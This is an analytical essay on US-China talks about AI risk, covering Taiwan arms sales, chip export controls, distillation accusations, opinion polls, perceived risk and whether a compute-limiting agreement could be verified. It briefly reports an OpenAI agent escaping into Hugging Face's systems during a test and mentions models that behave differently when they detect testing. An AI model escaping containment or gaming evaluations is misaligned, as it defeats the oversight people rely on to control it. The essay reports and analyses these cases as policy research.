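Trade lists and sanctions can still close a channel when they target the Chinese participants, as happened with the police institute and Li. Neither case involved chips. Beijing objected to cooperating through an institution or minister that Washington was punishing at the same time, rather than to controls in general.

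### Where AI fits

If AI risk talks follow this pattern, a large arms sale would threaten the military memorandum and any talks on military AI before it threatened the AI Dialogue, which the Treasury runs alongside trade. A visit to Taipei by a senior American politician could threaten all of them. However, the pattern is based on three closures after arms sales and one visit, and Beijing has never had to decide what to do with a standing AI channel after a large sale.

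The police institute's case has a close parallel in AI. In 2025 the Commerce Department added two Chinese AI organisations to the Entity List: Zhipu, a leading developer, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has hosted international meetings on AI safety. An exchange of testing methods would naturally involve organisations like these, and Beijing could reasonably ask why Washington wants help from laboratories it has blacklisted. Removing them from the list would take a unanimous vote of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, whereas adding a name takes only a majority.

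Washington also gave up little by removing the police institute, which did not compete with American companies and whose access to American equipment did not worsen the fentanyl problem. Zhipu, by contrast, builds models that compete with American ones. Advanced chips are even harder to trade away because they provide the computing power that makes dangerous models possible, so a concession meant to win Beijing's cooperation on AI risk could increase that risk.

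Unlike Chinese drug officials, who can discuss chemicals without mentioning chips, AI officials also cannot avoid the subject. Even when a meeting goes ahead after a new chip rule, the rule gives the Chinese side something else to talk about, as happened in Geneva.

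## What officials and scholars on both sides say is in the way

Officials in Washington and Beijing have said a good deal about what they want from AI risk talks and what they resent about each other. Their statements are better evidence of their demands than of their motives. Most requests are probably sincere, even if negotiators mean to trade some of them away, because a government that asks for something it doesn't want might get it. Officials face no such risk when they explain why talks failed, so they can choose whichever explanation suits them.

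Governments' omissions are harder to interpret than their statements. If Beijing doesn't mention arms sales to Taiwan in connection with AI, that could be because it sees no link or because Trump is already holding back the sale it objects to.

### What each government has asked for

Beijing has not published an agenda for the AI Dialogue. Xiao complained in early September that it had yet to set out clear objectives, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. The closest thing to a Chinese list came from analysts whom Reuters consulted in July, in a report that AsiaOne carried. They expected Beijing to ask about the American company Anthropic's Mythos model, how Washington would control the release of later frontier models, and whether Washington would restrict Chinese open-weight models.

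None of these items concerns Taiwan or chips. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Mythos had alarmed both countries because of its unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July the public still could not use it. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) said that Beijing privately feared a model it could not access. That doesn't prove Beijing worries about advanced AI in general, since any government would want to know more about a rival's hacking tool.

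The question about open-weight models is partly commercial, because Chinese developers have won users abroad by giving their models away. But according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), Chinese authorities had discussed restrictions of their own with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, partly because of Mythos. Beijing may object less to limits on Chinese models than to Washington setting them.

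Chinese leaders make broader demands in public. In July Xi criticised American curbs on sharing technology (Associated Press, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, 2026). In October Wang Yi, the foreign minister, said the two countries should go beyond guarding against risks and discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (*China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI*, Xinhua, 2026). In November Premier Li Qiang opposed creating a "digital iron curtain" (Tao and Yin, *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*, 2026).

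On the American side, Bessent has asked for help keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, warnings about incidents and an exchange of testing methods. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also spoke of "avoiding shared risks", according to ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026). But in June Bessent described America's "biggest risk" on AI as China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). The two governments can cooperate against terrorists, but not against the danger that one of them will overtake the other.

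| Request or complaint | Who made it | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss Mythos and controls on later US models | China, according to analysts, July 2026 | Neither dispute |
| Clarify whether Washington will restrict Chinese open-weight models | China, according to analysts, July 2026 | Neither dispute |
| End US curbs on sharing technology | Xi, July 2026 | Technology controls |
| Discuss global rules and standards | Wang, October 2026 | Neither dispute |
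| Stop arming Taiwan | Wang, August 2024 | Taiwan |
| Keep powerful models from non-state actors | Bessent, May 2026 | Neither dispute |
| Warn each other of serious incidents | Bessent, September 2026 | Neither dispute |
| Exchange testing methods | Bessent, November 2026 | Neither dispute |
| Stop copying US models | Bessent, July 2026; US agencies, September 2026 | Neither dispute |
| Keep chip limits out of the talks | US officials, May 2024 | Technology controls |

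Seven of the ten items concern neither Taiwan nor the technology controls, though one demand can matter more than the other nine. Still, Wang made his demand about Taiwan in talks on the whole relationship, not on AI alone. A Reuters guide to the AI disputes before the September summit, carried by The Straits Times as *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), covered military uses, copying, chips and regulation but did not mention Taiwan.

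### The dispute over copied models

Distillation means training one AI model on the output of another, usually a larger and more expensive one. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors distill their models without permission. According to Yusuf Mahmood, who testified to a House committee on China in April 2026, Chinese developers create fraudulent accounts, send a model huge numbers of queries and train their own models on the answers.

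American companies made the accusation before their government did. In February OpenAI complained to the same committee, and Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. In April, a month before Trump was due in Beijing, Kratsios accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of copying on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

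In a joint advisory on September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the agencies also inferred from the scale of the copying that it was a critical part of China's industrial policy on AI.

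The claim about the Chinese government matters most for the talks because it turns a commercial complaint into an accusation against the other negotiating party. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, since a company can count suspicious accounts but can't tell from them what officials in Beijing knew. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry rejected the charge the next day and called for more cooperation on AI.

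The two governments held their AI session in New York twelve days after the advisory, and Xi arrived in Washington the same week. The April accusation had not stopped the Beijing summit either. Accusations of copying, like new chip rules, seem unlikely to stop talks.

American companies' accusations that Chinese companies copy their models could limit what an agreement contains. A company can't show how it tests a model for dangerous abilities without revealing something about what the model can do and where its safeguards fail. American developers will be reluctant to reveal that to companies they accuse of copying them. The dispute also complicates Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. If Chinese companies copy the best American models and publish the results for anyone to download, criminals can get similar abilities without breaking into an American laboratory.

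Washington has complained about the copying and threatened to punish it. Xiao notes that Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and that China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Tao (2026) reported in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* that Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems shortly before a technology summit in Wuzhen in early November. The complaint about intellectual property could lead to new technology controls if Washington blacklists the companies.

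### Why Chinese writers suspect containment

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development on safety grounds, which he said would require cooperation with China. He also said the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on advanced chips, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

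China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering" and warned against confrontation. The state-run newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Their anger is understandable, because the essay argued both for a safety agreement with China and for holding China back. But Amodei does not speak for the US government. Washington had not adopted the idea Beijing objected to, and Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown.

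American officials have also given Beijing reason for suspicion by saying openly that they intend to stay ahead. Bessent has said that the United States can discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that it would put American "best practices" and "values" into AI models and spread them around the world. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at its AI governance centre, interprets these remarks as an attempt to write global rules from a position of strength.

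Cai Cuihong, the centre's deputy director, wrote that China would not join risk-assessment or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, cloud services or scientific exchange. But she supported mutual exchanges on incidents, testing methods and deepfake detection. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, summarised her views and those of other Chinese specialists in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

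The Fudan researchers treat chips as the most practical test of whether each side is sincere. They expect technical consultations on specific issues, not a lifting of all US controls at once. Xiao asks for even less. She wants Washington to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue and to stop treating every Chinese advance as a move in a contest. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), she argues that Washington should not view all AI governance through "technological containment". These conditions are much milder than the one The Economist attributed to Chinese officials in Geneva, who reportedly wanted the chip controls lifted first.

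Other prominent Chinese specialists accept the safety concern itself. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, told the Associated Press that it would be a mistake to dismiss the whole safety debate as geopolitics. He said China itself was paying more attention to the risk of losing control of AI systems.

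Chinese experts also give reasons other than suspicion of containment for refusing limits. At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, rejected American company leaders' calls for a slowdown. "Development is paramount," he said (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). If Beijing agrees with Gao, it would probably also reject a slowdown that applied equally to American companies, and a more courteous American tone would not change its answer. Meeting the mild conditions that Xiao and the Fudan researchers set might persuade Beijing to share testing methods but not to accept limits on development.

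### Taiwan's absence from the Chinese debate

Taiwan does not appear in Xiao's two essays, the Fudan analysis or Concordia AI's account of what Chinese specialists wrote around the time of the Beijing summit. Xiao and the Fudan researchers discuss US technology restrictions, and Cai warns about similar measures affecting cloud services and scientific exchange.

This is evidence that Chinese AI specialists do not see the Taiwan dispute as the obstacle to an AI agreement, but it is not strong evidence of the Chinese government's view. Specialists write about what they know, and a Chinese scholar has little freedom to propose keeping Taiwan out of another negotiation. Specialists may also think Taiwan's importance is too obvious to mention. Xiao wrote that progress required "a broader political environment" that makes technical cooperation possible, and a large arms sale could easily damage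 that environment.

All four texts appeared between May and September 2026, when the $14 billion package had not gone through, so their authors had no new large sale to object to. If Washington approves the package and their next essays still leave Taiwan out, the omission will be more informative.

Scholars do not decide when to suspend talks, so their writing is more useful for judging what China would ask for in an AI agreement than for predicting whether Beijing would cancel a meeting.

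### American arguments about the talks

Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, thinks the talks serve American security even if they produce nothing else. She told an Asia Society event in July that they show Washington where Chinese AI is going and where it is failing. Chow quotes her as saying that without them the United States would be less able to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

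Chu's argument may persuade Americans who think talks are a favour to Beijing, but it would worry a Chinese official. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control. If Beijing expects Americans to listen for weaknesses, it will send diplomats who know little about the technology or tell its experts to say less, which would also make the talks less useful for Chu's purposes.

American sceptics worry that Beijing uses talks to seek chips, and participants' accounts of the Geneva talks partly support this. According to Fudan University, Bessent suggested in May that China was interested in discussing guardrails because it was behind. After the Beijing summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell the best chips to a country that could copy them and overtake the United States. Trump argues that regulating AI would help China. Washington therefore has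 reason to see Chinese safety proposals as a way to catch up, and Beijing, which fears containment, has reason to see American ones as a way to stay ahead.

Before the September summit, Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura thought any loosening of export controls was likely to be off the table. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said the AI conversation was "getting caught in the ups and downs" of the wider relationship, a remark that could apply to disruptions over Taiwan, trade or anything else.

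At a Brookings discussion in October, some specialists looked for work both sides could do without first settling these disputes. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents that are already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. He thought such exchanges could improve safety without binding either country.

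James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a model for now, arguing that the two sides perceive the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. Neither reason involves Taiwan or chips. He thought standards, principles and guidelines, which are weaker forms of agreement, were more realistic.

### What people in unofficial dialogues report

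Unofficial dialogues give some idea of how Chinese and American experts talk when they don't have to defend a government's position. Xiao, who has taken part in them, wrote in May that many experts on both sides have similar concerns despite their political differences. They have discussed loss of control, cyberattacks, biological threats and the meaning of technical terms. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a dialogue on AI and national security, described shared concern about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. The dialogue he described matches the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in subject and dates.

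Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the Chinese side had shown real interest in discussing with US experts how to share information about AI and cyber incidents. Within days of her remark, the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel. Bessent had already proposed it, so the idea may not have come from the experts, but they had probably established that their Chinese counterparts would discuss it.

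People who join such dialogues for years tend to believe in dialogue, so they are a poor sample of either government, and their agreement about the dangers doesn't mean that their leaders agree. Still, their testimony weakens one version of the argument that the two sides see the risk differently, which is that Chinese and American experts can't understand each other's worries. Xiao concludes that the main obstacles are "less technical than political".

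She also says that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet than they once did, and that some worry taking part could harm their institutions or make later travel harder. She recommends meeting online or in other countries. The problem could also affect official talks. Governments have the authority to make commitments, but companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about frontier models, so diplomats will have less to agree about if experts stay away.

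### Broken promises and distrust

Each government thinks the other has broken promises. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing regularly cites the communiqué when Washington approves a new arms package. Washington replies that the commitment depended on China's peaceful approach to the island.

In September 2025, two weeks after trade negotiators met in Madrid, Washington extended its Entity List export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. China's Commerce Ministry complained that a series of new restrictions had followed the talks within weeks.

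The main American example, also about technology, is the September 2015 agreement between Xi and President Barack Obama that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. American officials later accused China of breaking it. The claim that Beijing probably knew about the copying of AI models therefore revives an old grievance, even though querying a model through a false account is different from hacking into a company.

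None of these promises was about AI risk, and the two governments have made too few promises on that subject for either to have a record of breaking them. The second round of AI talks agreed in August 2024 never happened, but neither government has publicly accused the other of bad faith over it. Distrust has come into the AI talks mainly from disputes over Taiwan, trade and espionage, so resolving some of those disputes should reduce it. This is consistent with what happened in 2023, when the United States removed the police institute from the Entity List and cooperation on drugs improved within months, although the two governments still distrusted each other on most things.

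But distrust can also undo a concession. Around the time of the Beijing summit, Washington approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in all. By late May Nvidia had not delivered any, according to the Fudan researchers. The American terms required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. The researchers wrote that this raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden "backdoors" that would give outsiders access to the chips.

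Distrust was probably not the only reason for the slow sales. Beijing wants its own chip industry, and domestic products made up more than 41 per cent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025. It might have discouraged purchases even if it trusted the United States completely. Still, the episode suggests that relaxing a control may bring less goodwill than Washington expects, especially if Beijing fears the conditions attached.

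Suspicion has also spread to the safety of AI products. Xiao notes that a Chinese government database reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Meanwhile, American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. Each accusation gives the other side a reason for its next restriction, so the distrust these disputes created now leads to new ones.

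Even so, some cooperation needs little trust. During a test in 2026, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Xiao, an open-source model from Z.ai helped to contain it. Z.ai is the international name of Zhipu, which Washington blacklisted in 2025, and in September the US agencies accused it and five other companies of copying. Nobody had to ask Z.ai for permission to use the model, so the help didn't depend on relations between the governments. An incident channel would require each government to believe that the other's warnings were complete and honest.

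## How seriously each government takes AI risk

Chinese and American specialists in unofficial dialogues describe similar dangers, but they don't negotiate for their governments. The two governments may be failing to agree because they fear different things, or because neither fears AI enough to give anything up. If they fear different things, we should expect solid agreements where their worries overlap and none elsewhere. If neither fears AI enough, we should expect only promises that require little of them, even where their worries overlap.

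### What researchers say

The best evidence would come from a survey that asked experts in both countries the same questions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposed one in July that would ask which risks the experts see and which remedies look promising. It predicted contradictory answers with no clear majority. Nobody appears to have published such a survey since.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what may be the largest survey of AI researchers, which gives a partial view of their concerns. It analysed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers online. In answer to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 per cent named existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently disables it. Another 4 per cent named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human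 values and under control, and about 11 per cent named malicious use.

This doesn't show that researchers dismiss catastrophe, because they named only their greatest worry, and catastrophe could be their second. They answered in mid-2024, before the models and incidents that alarmed both governments in 2026. About 300 respondents, 8 per cent of those who gave a country, worked in China. They could all answer a survey in English, so they probably follow Western debates more closely than many of their colleagues.

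Unfamiliarity with safety research may explain some of the calm about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about this research were the least concerned about catastrophe, though people who already worry may be more likely to read it.

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at two elite Chinese universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Eighty per cent expected AI to do more good than harm, and the students ranked it last among possible causes of human extinction, but 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate it.

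### What the two publics say

In April 2026 Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered American voters, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In a Gallup poll, 80 per cent of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9 per cent preferred speed.

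The most lopsided result comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In June, 78 per cent of 1,007 likely voters chose mandatory safety standards and 8 per cent chose no regulation. The wording helped, because it described the standards as a way to stop AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, and the alternative as leaving all responsibility with users. The institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, also recruited from opt-in web panels. But support for federal oversight was at least 59 per cent with all eight wordings it tried.

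Americans want AI safety rules but don't want to help China. A majority in Change Research's 2025 survey supported slowing Chinese AI development, and in the institute's poll 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported export controls on AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was. Public opinion therefore gives Trump room to regulate AI at home, but less room to relax chip controls in return for a Chinese promise.

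Few Chinese polls include direct questions about AI risk. One exception is *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The center surveyed 2,000 people in mainland China online, asking them to rate from 1 to 5 how threatening each of 17 problems was to their country.

| Threat to China | Average score |
|---|---|
| US–China strategic competition | 3.60 |
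| Technological blockade and decoupling | 3.28 |
| Taiwan Strait situation | 3.23 |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 |
| Uncontrolled general or super AI | 2.86 |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 |

Survey respondents ranked uncontrolled AI thirteenth, above nuclear war but below Taiwan and technology controls, the two disputes that people most often blame for how little the AI talks have achieved. They rated those two disputes almost equally, and 79 per cent said that American strategy aimed to contain China.

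Hostility does not rule out support for cooperation. In a late 2025 survey of 2,506 Chinese adults, 73 per cent saw the United States as a threat to China's national security, but 68 per cent thought the two countries had common interests in technological innovation (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, *Threat and Opportunity*, 2026).

### The limits of polling in China

Both Chinese surveys matched their samples to the population by age, gender and region, but this doesn't make people who answer long online questionnaires typical in other ways. Respondents may also hesitate to contradict official policy, and they learn about the United States mostly from state-controlled media.

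The Tsinghua center's survey gave some respondents positive, negative or neutral news about US–China trade before asking them to rate the United States out of 100. The average rating was 41 among those who read nothing, 48 among those who read positive news and 35 among those who read negative news. A few articles moved opinion that far, so Beijing could probably win public support for an AI agreement if it wanted one.

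That experiment was about trade. No published survey experiment or negotiation exercise from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested what would make Chinese and American participants accept an AI agreement.

Surveys of attitudes to AI can mislead even when people answer accurately. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports that more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* argues that such questions can't distinguish enthusiasm from the fear of being left behind. Millions of Chinese workers lost state jobs in the 1990s, and many people concluded that they should adopt whatever came next before it was too late. Someone who thinks this way could call AI beneficial and still be afraid of it.

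### Words and rules at home

China's written guidance on AI now includes extreme risks. China's most influential AI standards body released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in the framework about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. In July 2026, Xi also called for constantly refined measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. MIRI, an American research group, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence and collects encouraging statements to support that goal.

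Chinese practice has changed less. China has regulated generative AI since 2023, but Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that its earlier regulation emphasised political control, and that officials have only recently shifted their concern from the content AI systems produce to the actions they take. She cites Concordia AI figures showing that Chinese researchers published about 60 per cent more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025, but that only five of the ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year. Writing about China's AI safety institute, the Carnegie Endowment judged safety a potential priority that still came second to economic growth.

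In Washington, too, official documents are more cautious than the president. Xiao writes that the June 2026 executive order and memorandum emphasise cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use, and call for evaluations of frontier models. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the administration was considering in May a government review before companies could release new models. By July it was discussing voluntary standards.

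Trump has played down the danger. On September 13, a day after Amodei called for slower development, he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, adding that winning would help deal with the risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen in November he opposed global rules that could "control or stifle" AI (the article's paraphrase), while Xi repeated his call for human control.

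Xi sounds more worried about AI risk than Trump does, but his call for human control included no commitments. Neither leader has accepted a limit on how capable his own country's models may become.

Both governments have been more willing to act when they feared the other country would get hold of a model. In June, Washington ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, The Straits Times reported. Washington lifted the order for Fable after Anthropic added safeguards.

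Over the same weeks, China's Ministry of Commerce talked to Chinese companies about limiting overseas access to their models, and the limits could cover unreleased models too. Officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could fund Chinese start-ups. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed that the most sensitive models be kept inside the country or not released publicly at all. Such a rule could also improve safety, because it would keep dangerous open-weight models away from foreign criminals. But the ministry's discussions concerned who may use Chinese models, and nothing reported about them suggests that companies would have to make the models safer.

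### Where the worries overlap

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compared American and Chinese governance documents in their original languages and found strong or moderate agreement on subjects such as the transparency and reliability of AI systems. Few governments would object to reliable systems, however, so the dangers that leaders and officials single out are a better guide to how seriously each government takes AI risk.

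| Danger | United States | China | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Bessent's main stated purpose for the talks | Xi wants to prevent "abuses and malicious use" | Discussion, no commitment |
| Cyberattacks | Prominent in the June documents | Officials deeply worried about Mythos | Incident channel, promised |
| AI in military command | Bessent wants humans involved | Xi wants human control of AI in general | An understanding, on the American account only |
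| Loss of control | Trump doubts the warnings; officials want incident reports | Named by Xi and in the 2025 framework | Possibly covered by the incident channel |
| Pace of development | Trump wants to stay ahead | Growth comes first | Nothing |
| Political content | No comparable censorship | Central to regulation | Nothing |
| Harm to children and jobs | Growing concern, according to Xiao | Growing concern, according to Xiao | Nothing |

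The results match the two governments' shared worries fairly well, as this explanation predicts. But negotiators would start with shared worries whatever the real obstacle was, so the match is weak evidence. Harm to children and to jobs fits the pattern less well. Xiao thinks these may be the least politically sensitive subjects, but the governments reached no agreement on them in 2026, perhaps because each can protect its own children without the other's help.

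Some of the shared worries also overlap less than they seem to. Both governments fear AI-enabled cyberattacks by criminals, but Chinese officials also fear that Washington will use Mythos against China, and American officials fear that Chinese military intelligence will misuse American models. The two governments can work together against criminals, but cooperating on the other dangers is much harder because each mainly suspects the other.

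The United States and China have switched positions on the risk of losing control of AI. In Geneva in 2024, the Americans pressed the subject and the Chinese treated it as abstract. By 2026, Xi was warning about it and Trump was dismissing the people who did. If the two governments have never taken the risk equally seriously at the same time, their different views could explain why they have agreed so little about it. But those views reversed in only two years, so they are a less durable obstacle than the difficulty of verification.

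Misuse is a better test, because both governments say they fear it. Yet neither has imposed strict limits at home. The release standards under discussion in Washington were voluntary, and MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation which found that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. This supports the view that both governments fear AI too little to accept strict limits. Each might reply that such limits would handicap its own companies unless the other country adopted them too. If so, the obstacle is competition rather than a lack of concern, and an agreement would help.

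### Would more alarm bring restraint?

Alarm about Mythos's hacking ability in 2026 pushed Washington towards reviewing models before release and gave the US and Chinese governments a reason to talk. But it also led Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, to say that China needed its own Mythos.

Survey evidence suggests that people who see more risk in AI are not necessarily less supportive of its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) drew on a January survey of 1,000 people in each of nine places, including China, the United States and Taiwan. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The last had the least support in all nine places. Each extra point of perceived AI risk on a seven-point scale went with about 0.1 points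 more support for military use, although the researchers had expected less support.

The effect is small, and the survey can't show what causes it. Some respondents may think that if a technology is dangerous, their own army needs it. Others may simply think AI will have important effects, both good and bad.

A simple calculation shows why the kind of alarm matters. Suppose a government gains 10 by getting ahead in AI, loses 10 by falling behind, and neither gains nor loses in a close race. Each country that races also adds a 5 per cent risk of an accident in which both countries would lose 100 each. If both race, each expects to lose 10. A government that stops alone falls behind and still faces the risk from the other, so it expects to lose 15. If both stop, neither loses anything.

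Both governments would therefore prefer to stop together, but neither will stop alone, and either could gain 5 by racing secretly while the other kept its word. If each racer's accident risk rises above 10 per cent, a government does better by stopping, whatever the other does. But if the stakes of getting ahead or falling behind rise from 10 to 30, the accident risk has to exceed 30 per cent for this to be true.

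The more alarmed a government is about AI accidents, the more valuable an agreement becomes to it, until it is alarmed enough to stop without one. Alarm about the other country's power makes it less willing to stop alone and more tempted to cheat. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, warns that racing may harm every country if it means cutting corners on safety. Mythos raised both kinds of alarm because it showed what advanced models could do and which country had one.

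The escape of an OpenAI agent into Hugging Face's systems was closer to a pure accident. In the following months, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported slower development, but Trump did not.

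## Whether an AI agreement could be verified

Verification would remain a problem even if Washington and Beijing settled their disputes over Taiwan and technology controls, though its difficulty would depend on what they agreed to. Most of what the two governments have discussed so far would need little checking, but a limit on training powerful models would require checks that engineers are still developing.

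### What each rung of the ladder needs

Meetings require no verification, and governments often sign joint statements they cannot verify. In 2024 the US and Chinese presidents both promised to keep humans in charge of their nuclear command systems, though neither could inspect the other's. They probably did so because neither wanted a machine to launch his missiles anyway.

A broader rule on human control of weapons would be harder to accept without verification, because an army could gain by breaking it. Software determines whether a drone waits for an operator's approval, and a technician could change the setting an hour after an inspector left. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with the missiles covered by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which inspectors could tell apart by measuring neutrons. No instrument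 can show whether an officer made a decision or merely accepted one made by a machine.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well states could verify different AI agreements today and after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI weapons, it rates their ability to do so as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years. The understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen would therefore rest almost entirely on trust, even if Beijing confirmed it.

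An incident channel relies on each government to report its own incidents. Test calls can show that somebody answers, but not that the warnings are complete. A government that hides an incident risks exposure if the damage spreads abroad, which gives it some reason to call. The two governments could agree on the channel's thresholds and staffing without inspections.

Exchanging testing methods needs a little more verification. A laboratory that receives a test can run it on its own models to see whether it works, but can't tell whether the sender kept better tests to itself. Harack and colleagues thought states could already verify agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, if the sender accepts the danger of misuse. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked whether joint safety research would advance dangerous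 abilities, leak secrets or let a partner plant a backdoor. Tests for chemical and biological weapons abilities touch on national security secrets. Bucknall and colleagues found shared protocols and research on verification the most suitable areas for cooperation.

Rivals have worked together on verification before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped their governments make progress on arms control.

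The difficulty of verification therefore doesn't explain why the AI Dialogue has not held a working session or exchanged any tests yet. It becomes a serious obstacle on the fifth rung, where a government has to prove that something is not happening.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must establish that declared computing jobs are what their owners say they are, that those jobs obey the rules, that declared data centres are running no other jobs, and that there are no undeclared data centres.

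A government that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 per cent of cheating in declared data centres but find only 40 per cent of hidden data centres. The government would build a hidden one, and the chance of catching it would be about 40 per cent. Better checks on declared sites would not improve that figure.

### How many chips a forbidden run would need

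Suppose the two governments banned any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations that a chip performs. The number of chips such a run needs is

chips = operations ÷ (chip speed × share of that speed in use × seconds)

A chip that can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second achieves 8 × 10¹⁴ at 40 per cent use. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip does about 6.2 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of about 10²⁶ operations needs about 16,000 chips.

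Nvidia's H200 achieves roughly that speed with 8-bit numbers. With the more precise 16-bit numbers that many developers use in training, the chip is half as fast and the run would need 32,000 chips. A cheater willing to wait a year could finish the same run with 4,000. If better software halved the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model, 8,000 chips could produce in 90 days what the ban was meant to prevent.

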